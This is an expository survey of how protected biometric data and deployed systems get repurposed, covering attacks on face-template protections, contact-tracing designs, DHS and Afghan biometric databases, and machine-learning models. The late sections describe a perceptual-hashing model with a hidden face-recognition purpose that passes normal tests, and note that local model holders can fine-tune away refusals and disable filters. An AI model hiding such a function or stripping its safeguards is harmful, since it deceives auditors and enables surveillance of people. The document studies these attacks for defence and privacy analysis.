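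Some methods alter the photograph itself. Several of these come close to purpose limitation in the strict sense, because the altered picture is supposed to remain useful for tasks such as estimating a person's age or emotion, but not for identifying them. *GAN-Invert* (Kashyap and Ali, 2026) tested ten such methods. In its tests, the attacker has the altered pictures and knows which method produced them, but doesn't have the originals or the users' keys and settings. But the attacker can apply the same method to public portraits, using their own keys, and train a network on the results.

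Kashyap and Ali tested whether two standard recognition networks could pick the right person out of 1,000, using photographs other than the one under attack. The networks were right about 20% of the time on the altered pictures and between 75% and 95% of the time on the reconstructions, depending on the method. Increasing the number of people to 5,000 reduced accuracy by about 13%. Training the attack on one method took 5.2 hours on a single graphics processor, which would cost roughly $12 to rent for that long.

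Two of the ten methods, RiDDLE and Identity Transformers, use a password that is supposedly needed to restore the original face. Without it, Kashyap and Ali still obtained pictures that one of the recognition networks identified 80% and 92% of the time. Keeping the password secret did not help, because the altered picture itself contained enough of the face. In this respect, these methods protected the face less well than template encryption, where the attacker needed the key to reconstruct it.

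Kashyap and Ali also state a theorem that, for any transformation of limited distortion, some neural network can invert it almost perfectly. Their proof does not establish this, because a transformation could make small changes to two similar portraits that turn them into the same picture, and no network could then tell which was the original. Their experiments are better evidence, but they cover only ten methods.

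Kashyap and Ali also found that stronger protection made the pictures less useful. They had adjusted each method so that software could still estimate age, sex, race and emotion correctly about 89% of the time. When they increased the distortion until the altered picture no longer matched the person, accuracy on these tasks fell by 40%. Reconstruction became unstable at very high distortion, but by then the pictures were of little use for the permitted tasks either. The features that reveal someone's age or sex overlap heavily with those that reveal who they are, so it is hard to keep one and remove the other. An attacker also does not always need a picture. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes an attack that extracts the identity instead.

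### When the system has to answer

Even if the transformation loses nothing, the encryption is unbroken and the key never leaves secure storage, the system must still tell its users whether a face matches. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, asked how much an attacker can learn from those answers alone.

In the attack by Rahimi and colleagues, the attacker can submit any list of numbers as a new embedding, claim to be the victim, and see whether the system accepts it. The attacker can also run the recognition network on pictures of their choice, but never sees the stored template, encrypted or otherwise, and does not use the decryption key to read it. In tests with 300 people from the LFW dataset, the attack needed an average of 11,260 attempts per person at a false match rate of 0.1%, and 10,360 at a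 rate of 1%.

This was enough to recover the template almost exactly. The squared distance between the recovered and true templates was less than 0.0001, while the system with ArcFace accepts anything up to 1.18 at the stricter setting. Rahimi and colleagues then used an existing method to turn the recovered templates into portraits. The original system accepted these portraits more than 98% of the time.

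The attack works because a recognition system has to accept embeddings close to the stored template and reject those further away. The accepted embeddings form a region centred on the template, so an attacker who learns the region's shape accurately enough can locate the template. Each accept-or-reject answer reveals a little about that shape. With 11,260 answers, the attacker has about 22 for each of the template's 512 numbers, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish more than a million possibilities.

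Stronger encryption would not stop the attack, because it uses only correct answers from a system that works as intended. Limiting those answers to yes or no also helps little. Many encrypted systems return a similarity score, and against these Rahimi and colleagues needed at most 513 attempts. Hiding the score made the attack about 20 times longer but produced much the same portraits.

A portrait's usefulness on another system depends on what that system has. The table shows how often systems operating at a false match rate of 0.1% accepted the portraits that Rahimi and colleagues obtained from yes-or-no answers.

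| Where they tried the portrait | From ArcFace templates | From FaceNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, same photograph enrolled | 99% | 100% |
| Same network, different photograph | 77.3% | 95% |
| Different network, same photograph | 69% | 48.6% |
| Different network, different photograph | 55% | 33.6% |

The last row shows the case most like repurposing, because another organisation would normally have its own software and photographs. Success in that case is far from certain, but even the lower figure is more than 300 times the rate for a stranger. An organisation that can check several candidates by hand does not need a perfect match.

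Rahimi and colleagues believe their results apply to any protection method that preserves recognition accuracy. The argument is persuasive for encrypted systems like those they studied, which compare templates by ordinary distance. They did not test transformations such as PolyProtect or MLP-Hash, whose accepted region may have a shape less suited to the attack. They also did not run the complete encrypted yes-or-no decision. The attacker's own computing took under two seconds, but that excludes the time an encrypted system would need to answer thousands of requests.

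An ordinary user could not easily carry out this attack. Someone standing in front of a camera can present a face, a photograph or a mask, but cannot choose the 512 numbers that the network computes from it. The attacker must control the camera or gain access to the part of the system that comes after the recognition network. Limiting the number of attempts is also effective, since 11,260 attempts at five a day would take more than six years. Such a limit does not help against someone who already has a template and its key, because that person can reconstruct the face on a private machine and may need only one attempt.

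The operator, however, controls the camera and usually also the limit on matching requests. When it does, an operator that wants to recover its customers' faces from an encrypted database can raise that limit. The limit would be harder to get around if an independent party ran the matching and refused to answer thousands of requests about one person. This is easier for a phone or a bank account, where a genuine user makes a few attempts a day, than for a busy entrance, which compares every visitor with the whole database and produces thousands of answers in normal use.

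## Can protected faces still be linked to the same person?

Someone who wants to repurpose a face database may not need to recover any faces. Suppose an addiction clinic stores protected templates with treatment records but no names, and an employer stores protected templates of its staff under their names. If the employer obtains the clinic's database and can tell which templates in the two databases come from the same person, it learns which of its staff are in treatment, even if the clinic's templates can't be turned back into faces.

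If the clinic and the employer use different keys, no one should be able to tell whether a protected face from each belongs to the same person. Researchers long paid less attention to this property, called unlinkability, than to irreversibility, and some judged it only by looking at graphs of comparison scores.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues (2018), in *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, proposed a numerical measure of unlinkability. It uses a linkage function, which is any method that takes two protected templates and returns a score. The tester protects the same people's templates with several sets of keys, as if everyone had enrolled with several organisations, then scores pairs of templates from the same person and pairs from different people. If every score is equally likely for both kinds of pair,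 the linkage function can't help tell whether two templates come from the same person.

For each score s, the likelihood ratio LR(s) is the probability of that score for the same person divided by its probability for different people. Another number, ω, describes how likely a match was before anyone saw the score. It is the prior probability that the templates belong to one person, divided by the prior probability that they do not. If LR(s) × ω is greater than 1, the local value is

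D(s) = 2 × (LR(s) × ω) / (1 + LR(s) × ω) − 1

and otherwise it is 0.

Suppose two templates from the same person are three times as likely to produce a given score as two templates from different people, and both cases were equally likely beforehand, so ω is 1. Given that score, the probability that the templates belong to the same person is 75%, and the probability that they belong to different people is 25%. The local value is the difference, 0.5. If only same-person pairs can produce a score, its local value is 1.

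The global value is the average of the local values over all scores from same-person pairs. It runs from 0 for a fully unlinkable system to 1 for a fully linkable one. However, different risks can produce the same average. A global value of 0.07 could mean that an attacker can link 7% of same-person pairs with near certainty and the rest not at all, or that the attacker gets a weak hint about many more. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend publishing the local values too.

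Testers usually assume equal priors, which is the worst case, equivalent to an attacker choosing between only two people. If the other database contains 1,001 people, the score in the example raises the probability of a match from 0.1% to 0.3%. But an attacker who also knows people's ages and home towns could first narrow the choice to a few candidates.

### A good value holds only for the methods tested

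Gomez-Barrero and colleagues tried the measure on four protected systems, using each system's own comparison method as the linkage function. Iris and signature templates scored 0, face templates 0.07, and finger vein templates 0.92. Two older tests would have passed the finger vein templates as unlinkable. One of those tests only checked whether errors increased when the templates had different keys. Errors rose from 1.91% to 4.48%, but an attacker who is wrong less than 5% of the time can still link almost everyone.

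They then tried three other linkage functions on the face system. Two scored 0.06 and 0.08. The third used the secret key to approximately reconstruct the original templates before comparing them, and scored 0.25. They took the highest value as the result for the whole system, since an attacker can choose the best method.

A measured value is therefore a minimum. It can rise if someone finds a better linkage function, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The value also depends on the threat model, so the 0.07 measured for this system doesn't apply to an operator that has the keys.

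Index-of-Max hashing stores only the positions of the largest numbers after random projections or reorderings. Its designers compared templates made with different keys and found that scores for the same person overlapped heavily with scores for different people. They concluded that an attacker would be unable to link the templates even with the keys.

Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues (2019), in *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same fingerprint data, with 500 samples from 100 people. Their attacker has two templates and both keys, estimates some of the original features behind each template, and compares the estimates instead of the templates themselves. For the version with random projections, this was right for 95% of same-person pairs and 99% of different-person pairs. For the version with random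 reorderings, it was right for 83% of both. If the two kinds of pair are equally likely, these results correspond to about 0.93 and 0.55 on Gomez-Barrero and colleagues' scale.

The attack takes a few seconds. Recovering the exact fingerprint features would take about 2³⁴³³ operations for the first version, far more than any computer could perform. For the second, Atighehchi and colleagues found no better way to recover the features than guessing. Both versions could therefore be described as irreversible in the strict sense, even though an attacker can link a person's records.

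Renewing a template did not reliably help either. In one test on the second version, the attacker had an old template, its key and the key of the replacement, but not the replacement. Features built from the old template matched the replacement in 25% of positions on average, above the 11% the system required. The lowest match was 3%, so the attack would not always have worked.

### Several records of one face

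IronMask, a method for protecting ArcFace embeddings, has a different weakness. The method is a fuzzy commitment, which ties each face to a random codeword, in this case a list of 512 numbers with only 16 of them nonzero. The system stores a hash of the codeword and a rotation that turns the person's embedding into the codeword.

An attacker with one stored rotation has about 2¹¹⁵ possible codewords to choose from. IronMask claimed a corresponding level of security against known attacks, as well as unlinkability. But if the person enrols again, the second rotation must also turn the right embedding into a list that is mostly zeros. Almost no wrong guess satisfies both conditions, so the two records together determine the embedding.

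*Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* (Zhu and Wang, 2024) calculates how long the search would take. The attacker has several protected records of the same person and needs no other secret. The times in the table are estimates for a single laptop, based on the measured speed and success rate of each step.

| What the person enrolled with | Records the attacker has | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
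| Exactly the same embedding each time | 2 | 1.7 years |
| Exactly the same embedding each time | 3 | 4.8 days |
| Real photographs in similar poses | 3 | 104 days |
| Real photographs in more varied poses | 3 | 1.5 years |

A hundred such machines could do the 104 days' work in about one day. The attack becomes much harder as the photographs differ more. In simulations with very different embeddings, attacking three records would have taken almost 5,000 years.

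The attacker also has to know, or guess, which records belong to the same person. This is easy for an operator that kept a customer's leaked template after replacing it, or for two companies that both store names with their templates.

Zhu and Wang suggest adding noise to each embedding before protecting it and hiding the real rotation among about a million decoys. They estimate that an attacker would then face about 2⁶³ possibilities, far fewer than originally claimed. The system would need about two seconds to check each person.

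### A test on aid recipients

Humanitarian organisations have strong reasons to worry about what later happens to their databases. Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) recall in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* that the Taliban obtained biometric devices the US Army had left behind in Afghanistan and used them to find out who had ties to the army. The team, from the biometrics organisation Simprints, the Idiap research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, planned for someone who takes a device and extracts the algorithms and all the keys.

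They chose PolyProtect, the method that combines groups of embedding values with a key, and tested it on photographs of 942 people from a field project in Ethiopia. The unprotected templates had a global linkability of 0.757. PolyProtect reduced this to about 0.08 with random keys and to between 0.06 and 0.08 with keys checked for unlinkability.

These values are good, but they come from comparing protected templates directly, as the designers of Index-of-Max hashing had done. In Stragapede and colleagues' threat model, the thief also has the keys. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues have since used keys to invert most PolyProtect templates made with random keys, and anyone who inverts two templates can compare the resulting embeddings. Their experiments used somewhat different settings, so their success rates can't be converted into a linkability value for the Ethiopian system, but they make 0.08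 hard to accept as its value under full disclosure.

A low linkability score can also result from poor recognition. Stragapede and colleagues tested fingerprints from a project in Ghana, which scored only 0.277 without any protection. The network's error rate on these fingerprints was about 40%, so even unprotected templates were hard to link.

An operator with all the keys may not need to link templates to each other, because it can apply each key in turn to a photograph. When Stragapede and colleagues tested this, the right person came first in 93.7% to 97.4% of searches, depending on the overlap between groups of values, compared with 98.1% without protection.

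Stragapede and colleagues also tested an attack that combines several protected templates. They made the templates from one embedding with different keys and gave the attacker all the keys. At any given overlap, the attack recovered the embedding more often as the number of templates increased. The equation count from PolyProtect's original security argument explains this, because each template adds equations for the same 512 unknowns. In this version, a template without overlap provides 74 equations, so seven templates provide 518, which is more than the number of unknowns.

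With a single template, the same attack almost never succeeded at overlaps of up to 4. Templates that look safe on their own may therefore be unsafe once two organisations pool their records. The attack would probably be harder if each template came from a different photograph, as it was for IronMask, because the embeddings would no longer be identical.

### When the service provider is the adversary

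Some systems try to hide the user's face from the organisation that recognises them. For example, a customer's phone alters a photograph and sends only the altered version to a bank, which can recognise the customer but is not supposed to see the face. *FaceLinkGen* treats the service provider as the adversary. The provider runs the system as agreed and does not break into anything, but it tries to reconstruct the faces from what it receives. It can also put other photographs through the protection method and see the results. In the systems tested, the user holds no secret key.

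The researchers trained a copy of a face recognition network on protected photographs of 30,000 people. From each protected photograph, it learned to compute the embedding that the ordinary network would have computed from the original. An image generator then turned these embeddings into portraits, which the researchers checked with two commercial face recognition services, Face++ and Amazon, at their strictest settings. For Face++, the strictest setting had a false match rate of one in 100,000.

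| Protection method | Accepted by Face++ | Accepted by Amazon | Accepted by Amazon, compared with a different photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 78.4% |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 41.9% |

The test in the last column is the most relevant to reuse elsewhere. Portraits made from unprotected embeddings passed it 92.6% of the time, so PartialFace offered hardly any protection.

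MinusFace and PartialFace had appeared to resist reconstruction in earlier tests, but the researchers found that the attacking network in those tests had been poorly trained. When they trained the same kind of network better, both services accepted at least 99.8% of its reconstructions.

DecoyFace did resist that attack. It replaces the information needed to rebuild the picture with information from another person's face, so the reconstruction shows that person instead. But the protected version must still contain enough identifying information for the bank to recognise the customer, and the new attack extracts it. The DecoyFace result is slightly less certain because the code was not public and the researchers had to rebuild the method from its published description.

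Limiting how often a provider can use the protection method would not help much, because the attack on MinusFace came close to its full success rate with photographs of about 2,000 people.

The embeddings may be more useful to a provider than the portraits. For MinusFace and PartialFace, the recovered embeddings were closer to the true ones than the embeddings of two photographs of the same person usually are to each other. A bank could therefore compare them with a database from elsewhere. The researchers did not test such searches on these systems, but they did predict personal traits from the protected data without making a portrait. They identified sex correctly in 89% to 93% of cases, compared with 94% for the original photographs.

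They did test linking on a different type of protection, which people can apply to photographs before posting them online. It is meant to stop a face search engine from recognising the person while friends still can. The adversary is a company that collects photographs from the web and can run the protection tools itself. It trained its attack on 2,048 photographs of 1,024 people. The table shows how often the right person came first in a search of 107,676 images, almost all of them unprotected photographs of other people.

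| Protection method | One photograph protected, before attack | One photograph protected, after attack | Both photographs protected, before attack | Both photographs protected, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% | 88.5% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% | 91.1% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% | 62.0% |

When only one of the two photographs was protected, all four methods defeated an ordinary search, but the attack restored between 48.4% and 89.6% of the links. The test involved only 192 people, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the change.

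PerceptFace and WDP failed to prevent linking when both photographs were protected, even before any attack. PerceptFace changes a person's face in much the same way each time, which gives that person a stable pseudonym. A search engine can then collect all of someone's protected photographs without knowing who the person is, and a name attached to one photograph identifies the rest.

These results do not apply to methods with keys. The researchers recommend adding a secret key, because an attacker who lacks it cannot produce the examples needed to train the attack. This can protect customers from a bank only if the customers keep the keys themselves.

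### Finding people who enrol twice

Organisations sometimes have a good reason to link records. For example, the aid project behind PolyProtect's recent development wants to find people who enrol twice. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues measured how far individual keys prevent this. When every enrolment had its own key, the system failed to match about 90% of pairs from the same person, even at a loose false match rate of 1%. When everyone shared one random key, it matched these pairs about as reliably as it did without protection.

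The random keys in that comparison leave templates easy to invert. Recognition was less accurate with keys selected to resist inversion, and Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues say that improving accuracy is the next step. Large programmes will need considerably better accuracy, because a database of 10,000 people contains almost 50 million pairs, and even a false match rate of 0.01% would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Each could lead to an honest person losing their aid if nobody investigated it properly.

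An organisation can look for duplicates without a shared key. If it has everyone's individual keys, it could search its database whenever a new person enrols, as in Stragapede and colleagues' identification test. But their system also has to work on phones without an internet connection. If someone enrols on two phones, the organisation can discover this only after it combines the records, and by then it has only protected templates to compare.

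The aid organisation therefore deliberately gives up unlinkability within the system when it uses a shared key, and recipients who need food are in a poor position to object. Comparing two stored templates does not require the key, so anyone who later controls the database can check it for duplicates or match it against another database that uses the same key. With the key, they can also search it for a person in a photograph. To return to individual keys, the organisation would have to photograph everyone again, because it could not recover the original embeddings from truly irreversible templates.

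## What happened when operators of deployed data systems wanted another use?

The attacks on face templates took place in laboratories. An operator that wants to repurpose its own system seldom needs such an attack, because it already has the records and often the keys. Its options depend largely on what data the designers chose to collect and where they stored it. The Covid-19 contact-tracing apps are a good example, because two quite different designs did the same job at the same time.

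### Two ways to trace contacts

DP-3T, a design by a group of European universities, and Singapore's TraceTogether both used Bluetooth. Each phone broadcast a frequently changing identifier and recorded those of nearby phones. The two systems differed mainly in who created the identifiers.

*Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes the DP-3T design and compares it with TraceTogether. In TraceTogether, a central server kept a permanent pseudonym for each user, used it to generate changing identifiers, and sent these to the user's phone. If a user tested positive and agreed, the phone uploaded the identifiers it had recorded from other phones, and the server worked out whom to warn.

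Most contact records therefore stayed on people's phones and tokens, as the government stressed, but the keys for reading them were on its server. With those keys, someone could trace an identifier stored on a seized phone back to the account that had broadcast it. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets police demand any computer data they consider "necessary or desirable" for an investigation from anyone believed able to access it. According to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, this power also covered data from SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers.

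In DP-3T, each phone creates its own identifiers from a random secret. A user who tests positive uploads that secret but not a list of contacts. The server sends the secret to all other phones, which use it to calculate that user's identifiers and check whether they have recorded any of them. The server never has a record of who met whom or who received a warning.

| | TraceTogether | DP-3T |
|---|---|---|
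| Who creates the identifiers | Central server | Each phone |
| What an infected user uploads | Identifiers of phones nearby | The secret behind their own identifiers |
| Who works out who was exposed | Central server | Each phone |
| What the server's keys and data reveal | Which accounts were near infected users, and which account broadcast a given identifier | Which identifiers infected users broadcast |

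Troncoso and colleagues wanted technical limits to stop anyone from widening the system's purpose after the crisis. They wrote that the server cannot "be coerced or subpoenaed to make other data available". This is true of the server because it does not hold those data.

The phones are less secure. A single seized phone yields a list of random identifiers that mean little on their own. But each phone also stores its own recent secrets, usually for 14 days, so investigators who had two people's phones could in principle check whether they had been near each other.

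DP-3T's protection also depended on the app staying unchanged. Troncoso and colleagues counted the app's developers among the possible adversaries, but assumed they would not alter the app because others would notice. An update that made phones upload their contact records would have removed most of the protection.

Apple and Google also controlled part of the system. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) notes that SwissCovid, the Swiss app based on DP-3T, was the first official release to use interfaces developed by the two companies. A health authority that wanted to widen the app's purpose could not rewrite those interfaces, but the app's users had to trust both companies as well.

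Others objected that DP-3T did too little to protect infected users. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that it reveals too much about them, and describes an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy. In the simplest version of DP-3T, anyone with enough Bluetooth receivers could link an infected person's past broadcasts and reconstruct some of their movements. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged this and offered a version that prevents it but requires phones to download more data. On Switzerland's worst day, with 1,390 new cases, each phone would have had to download 3.82 megabytes instead of 0.04.

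### The case for a new purpose

Singapore's government had a serious argument for letting the police use TraceTogether data. Balakrishnan told parliament that police might need the data after a murder or a terrorist attack, and that it was unreasonable to deny them whole classes of data when lives were at stake. Police could already obtain telephone and bank records under the same law. In February 2021, he said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021).

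The government erred by first promising something else. Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his earlier assurances. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) pointed out that several ministers had given such assurances since at least mid-2020, and argued that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear from the start. Most residents were already taking part by the time the government corrected the record.

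In MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised a law restricting police use of the data to serious offences, which would narrow a power the police already had. Public debate and a statute are a much better basis for a new use than an amended privacy statement, but they came too late for people who had joined on the old terms.

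DP-3T would have made the data about as hard to use for a murder inquiry as for political surveillance. Troncoso and colleagues accepted that contact data might be of great value to epidemiologists, but did not design the system to share data for research or to find places where infections were common. A government that adopts this kind of design gives up some uses that many people would welcome, along with the harmful ones.

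### A border database with many users

Biometric registers are harder to restrict this way, because their purpose is to recognise people. The American database IDENT began in 1994 at the Immigration and Naturalization Service. It was originally meant for a study of repeat offenders at the south-western border, according to Biometric Update's *Inside the HART of the DHS Office of Biometric Identity Management*. By 2006, the *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT)* described it as a system for the whole Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2020, DHS's *Office of Biometric Identity Management (OBIM)* gave its size as more than 250 million biometric identities.

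DHS's later *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT)* (2012) lists purposes including border management, intelligence and background checks, followed by "other administrative uses". The users included immigration officers, the coast guard, embassies, the armed forces, state and local police, and foreign governments. Some of the new uses are hard to object to, such as helping identify unknown people.

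IDENT did restrict access to its data. An agency that supplied data could decide which others could see it, and agencies outside DHS had to sign written agreements, which administrators enforced through access settings and audits. Some users received only a yes or no and had to contact the operator for more information. But DHS administered these controls itself, and its own agencies did not need such agreements. In 2012 it was still developing filters for people with special legal protection, such as certain immigrants whose details officials generally may not disclose.

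The 2012 assessment also promised that local police would not be able to access trusted travellers' data during a routine traffic stop. These travellers register with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to get through border checks faster.

In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents identify people from a photograph of their face or fingerprints. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) cites a leaked email with instructions to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, had previously used such technology mainly at ports of entry.

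The legal organisation Just Futures Law (2026) says the app compares each picture with hundreds of millions of CBP or DHS records, apparently including photographs from the trusted-traveller programmes. 404 Media, relying partly on an internal DHS privacy analysis, reports that the app searches about 200 million images and that the systems searched include CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which checks travellers' faces. The app also draws on IDENT.

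ICE is not a local police force, so its use of trusted-traveller photographs would not break the exact wording of the 2012 promise. But Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that ICE wants to extend its face recognition to thousands of police officers. If those officers' searches include the same photographs, local police could do at a traffic stop roughly what DHS had ruled out.

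Whether anyone properly authorised the new use is in dispute. In Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app raises alarms over expansion of domestic surveillance*, Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) says Congress never authorised DHS to use face recognition in this way. Chicago and Illinois have sued DHS. A coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) complains that ICE did not carry out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app, even though DHS's own preliminary analysis indicated that one was required.

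Each search can also enlarge the collection. Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, quotes a DHS document in which the department accepts that agents may photograph US citizens. The department keeps these photos in its Automated Targeting System, which supports its watchlists.

Protected templates would probably not have prevented any of this, because DHS would have held the keys.

### When a government falls

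The Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan in August 2021 was an extreme change of control. Foreign governments and institutions had paid for large registers of Afghans, and the US military had its own. From 2004, the military used its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) to identify people who might pose a security risk. It also enrolled people who applied to work on its bases or worked on US-funded projects, and after the takeover those records could mark them as enemies.

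Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems. Its clearest account of actual use comes from a former military commander whom the Taliban detained for 12 days in November 2021. He said they took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE, a handheld American device he knew from his training. He said they told him they would kill him if the device confirmed that he had been in the military. They found no match and released him.

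This is good evidence that the Taliban tried to use a captured device, but it does not show that the device helped them identify anyone. Stragapede and colleagues state that the Taliban used such devices to find people with ties to the army, but this case does not establish that. The evidence about the other systems is weaker.

| System | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access or use |
|---|---|---|
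| ABIS and HIIDE devices | Records of at least 2.5 million people, with several thousand profiles on some devices | Reported capture of devices, and one detailed account of an unsuccessful search |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Biometrics, addresses and details of relatives | Sources disagree about access |
| Afghan police and army biometrics (AABIS) | Fingerprints, iris scans and photographs | Unknown |
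| Electronic identity cards | Biometrics, family details, religion and profession | Feared, with no specific case described |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and cars | Judges suspected it, partly from second-hand reports of an arrest |
| Intelligence service payroll | Staff records | A former official reported seized equipment, but Human Rights Watch could not verify access |

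The captured devices may have been less of a danger than payroll systems such as APPS. The devices gave only limited access because most of the data were on secure servers elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases*, which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. One former official said the Taliban had access to APPS. But a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technical staff believed the US government had removed the servers.

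More recent evidence suggests that the Taliban do use biometrics against former officials. EUAA's *Afghanistan* (2026), a report by the EU's asylum agency, cites sources who say the Taliban have used biometrics to identify former government personnel and dismiss them from the security forces. It also cites former soldiers who had trouble registering vehicles because a required biometric check sometimes revealed their past service. The report does not say which database these checks rely on, and the Taliban may have combined old records with data they collected themselves.

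The Taliban had also shown interest in such data before. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* cites reports from 2016 and 2017 that insurgents stopped buses and used biometric scanners to find passengers to execute, so those who funded the later registers had some warning.

Permissions offered little protection once the government had changed, because a password or key is a weak restriction if the new government can reach the person who knows it. The identity-card system let regional offices see only people from their own region, but staff in Kabul with the right permissions could look up everyone. An anonymous source told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company maintaining one of the systems to force the company to continue, which it refused to do. A judge reported that the Taliban had ordered a court administrator to hand over his password to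 a database of criminal cases.

Some Afghans had protected themselves by keeping their real jobs out of the identity card database. A former deputy commander said on his application that he was a farmer, and five judges did not disclose that they were judges. Their fingerprints could still identify them, however, and they were still on the payroll.

Leaving names out of a database does not prevent it from being repurposed. PRIO's *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* describes how the UN refugee agency scanned the irises of returning Afghans to stop people from collecting a cash grant twice. The agency stored the images anonymously, but the system could still tell whether a person being scanned was in the database. Anyone who took over the system could therefore use it to learn that someone had returned as a refugee, without knowing their name.

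### A matching model with a hidden purpose

Client-side scanning raises a different problem, because a supplier could build in a second purpose before anyone uses the system. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so they cannot read the messages they carry. Under client-side scanning, a user's phone would check each picture before encrypting it and report any that matched a list of known illegal images, mainly of child sexual abuse.

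The phone stores a perceptual hash of each illegal image instead of the image itself. A perceptual hash is a short code or list of numbers that changes little when someone crops or otherwise edits a picture. Newer systems compute it with a neural network, which makes the hash essentially an embedding. The phone flags any picture whose hash is close enough to a stored one. Supporters argue that this limits the system to finding copies of known images.

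*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a system could also look for a particular person. The researchers assumed an attacker who supplies the matching model and sets its threshold, perhaps under a government mandate. The attacker also has photographs of the target, can add a few images to the list, and receives the pictures that phones flag.

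Jain and colleagues trained ten ordinary models and ten with a hidden face-recognition function, each for a different target. The table shows the median results.

| | Ordinary models | Models with the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people matched to the right person | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
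| Flagged copies that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| False alarms per million ordinary pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The altered models found copies as well as ordinary models did, so normal performance tests would not reveal the second function. They did not recognise faces in general. Their success varied considerably between targets, and in a collection of face photographs they wrongly flagged about 83 pictures per million as the target. An attacker scanning billions of pictures would get many false matches, but could sort through them with ordinary face recognition.

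The attacker needs to add only one image to the list, and it can look like the illegal ones rather than an obvious portrait. This worked with no loss of accuracy in tests, where the researchers used pictures of dogs in place of illegal material. A child-protection organisation inspecting the list, as has been proposed for such systems, might therefore miss the hidden purpose.

An auditor with photographs of the target could detect it by seeing that the model flags that person much more often than others, and Jain and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But the auditor would have to know whom to test for, and a government searching for a dissident or a journalist's source is unlikely to tell them.

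The study does not show that anyone has done this in a deployed system. The attack requires someone to control the model, influence the list and receive the flagged pictures. Dividing these tasks between independent organisations would make the attack harder. However, Jain and colleagues note that laws proposed at the time would have allowed the same organisation to provide the detection tools and host the list.

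## Can a use restriction be built into a model's weights?

Jain and colleagues hid a second use in the weights of a matching model. Other researchers have instead tried to train models that are hard to adapt to a second use, even for someone who can freely change the weights.

Developers ordinarily restrict a model's use by training it to refuse certain requests, and often by adding a separate filter that checks the output. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch off the filter and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Restricting access to the weights is not reliable either. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites Meta's language model Llama, which leaked online even though Meta had restricted who could have it.

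### Making misuse as expensive as starting over

Henderson and colleagues give the example of an oppressive government that adapts a published language model to identify dissidents. This is easy with an ordinary model, which already handles language well and needs few examples of the new task. Henderson and colleagues want to remove this advantage for harmful tasks and keep it for all others. Ideally, adapting the published model to identify dissidents would work no better than training a new model from scratch.

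A restricted model can need more examples to learn the forbidden task, which matters if examples are scarce, or more training steps, which matters if computing is expensive.

Neither cost can exceed that of training from scratch, because the holder can always discard the weights and train a new model. This limit is low for a small image classifier. It is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). But few attackers would have to pay that much if a similar unrestricted model is free to download.

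The first designs did not take fine-tuning into account. Non-transferable learning, introduced in 2021, trains a classifier to give wrong answers on a forbidden kind of input and pushes the network's internal representations of permitted and forbidden inputs apart. This works against someone who uses the model unmodified, but *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that it does almost nothing against someone who fine-tunes the model first.

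Henderson and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning while training the model. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model with a view to how it will respond to later training. In a small experiment with a BERT-style language model, the method largely prevented an attacker from fine-tuning the model to identify people's gender, and the model still classified their professions as well as before. Adversarial training without meta-learning did little to hinder the attacker.

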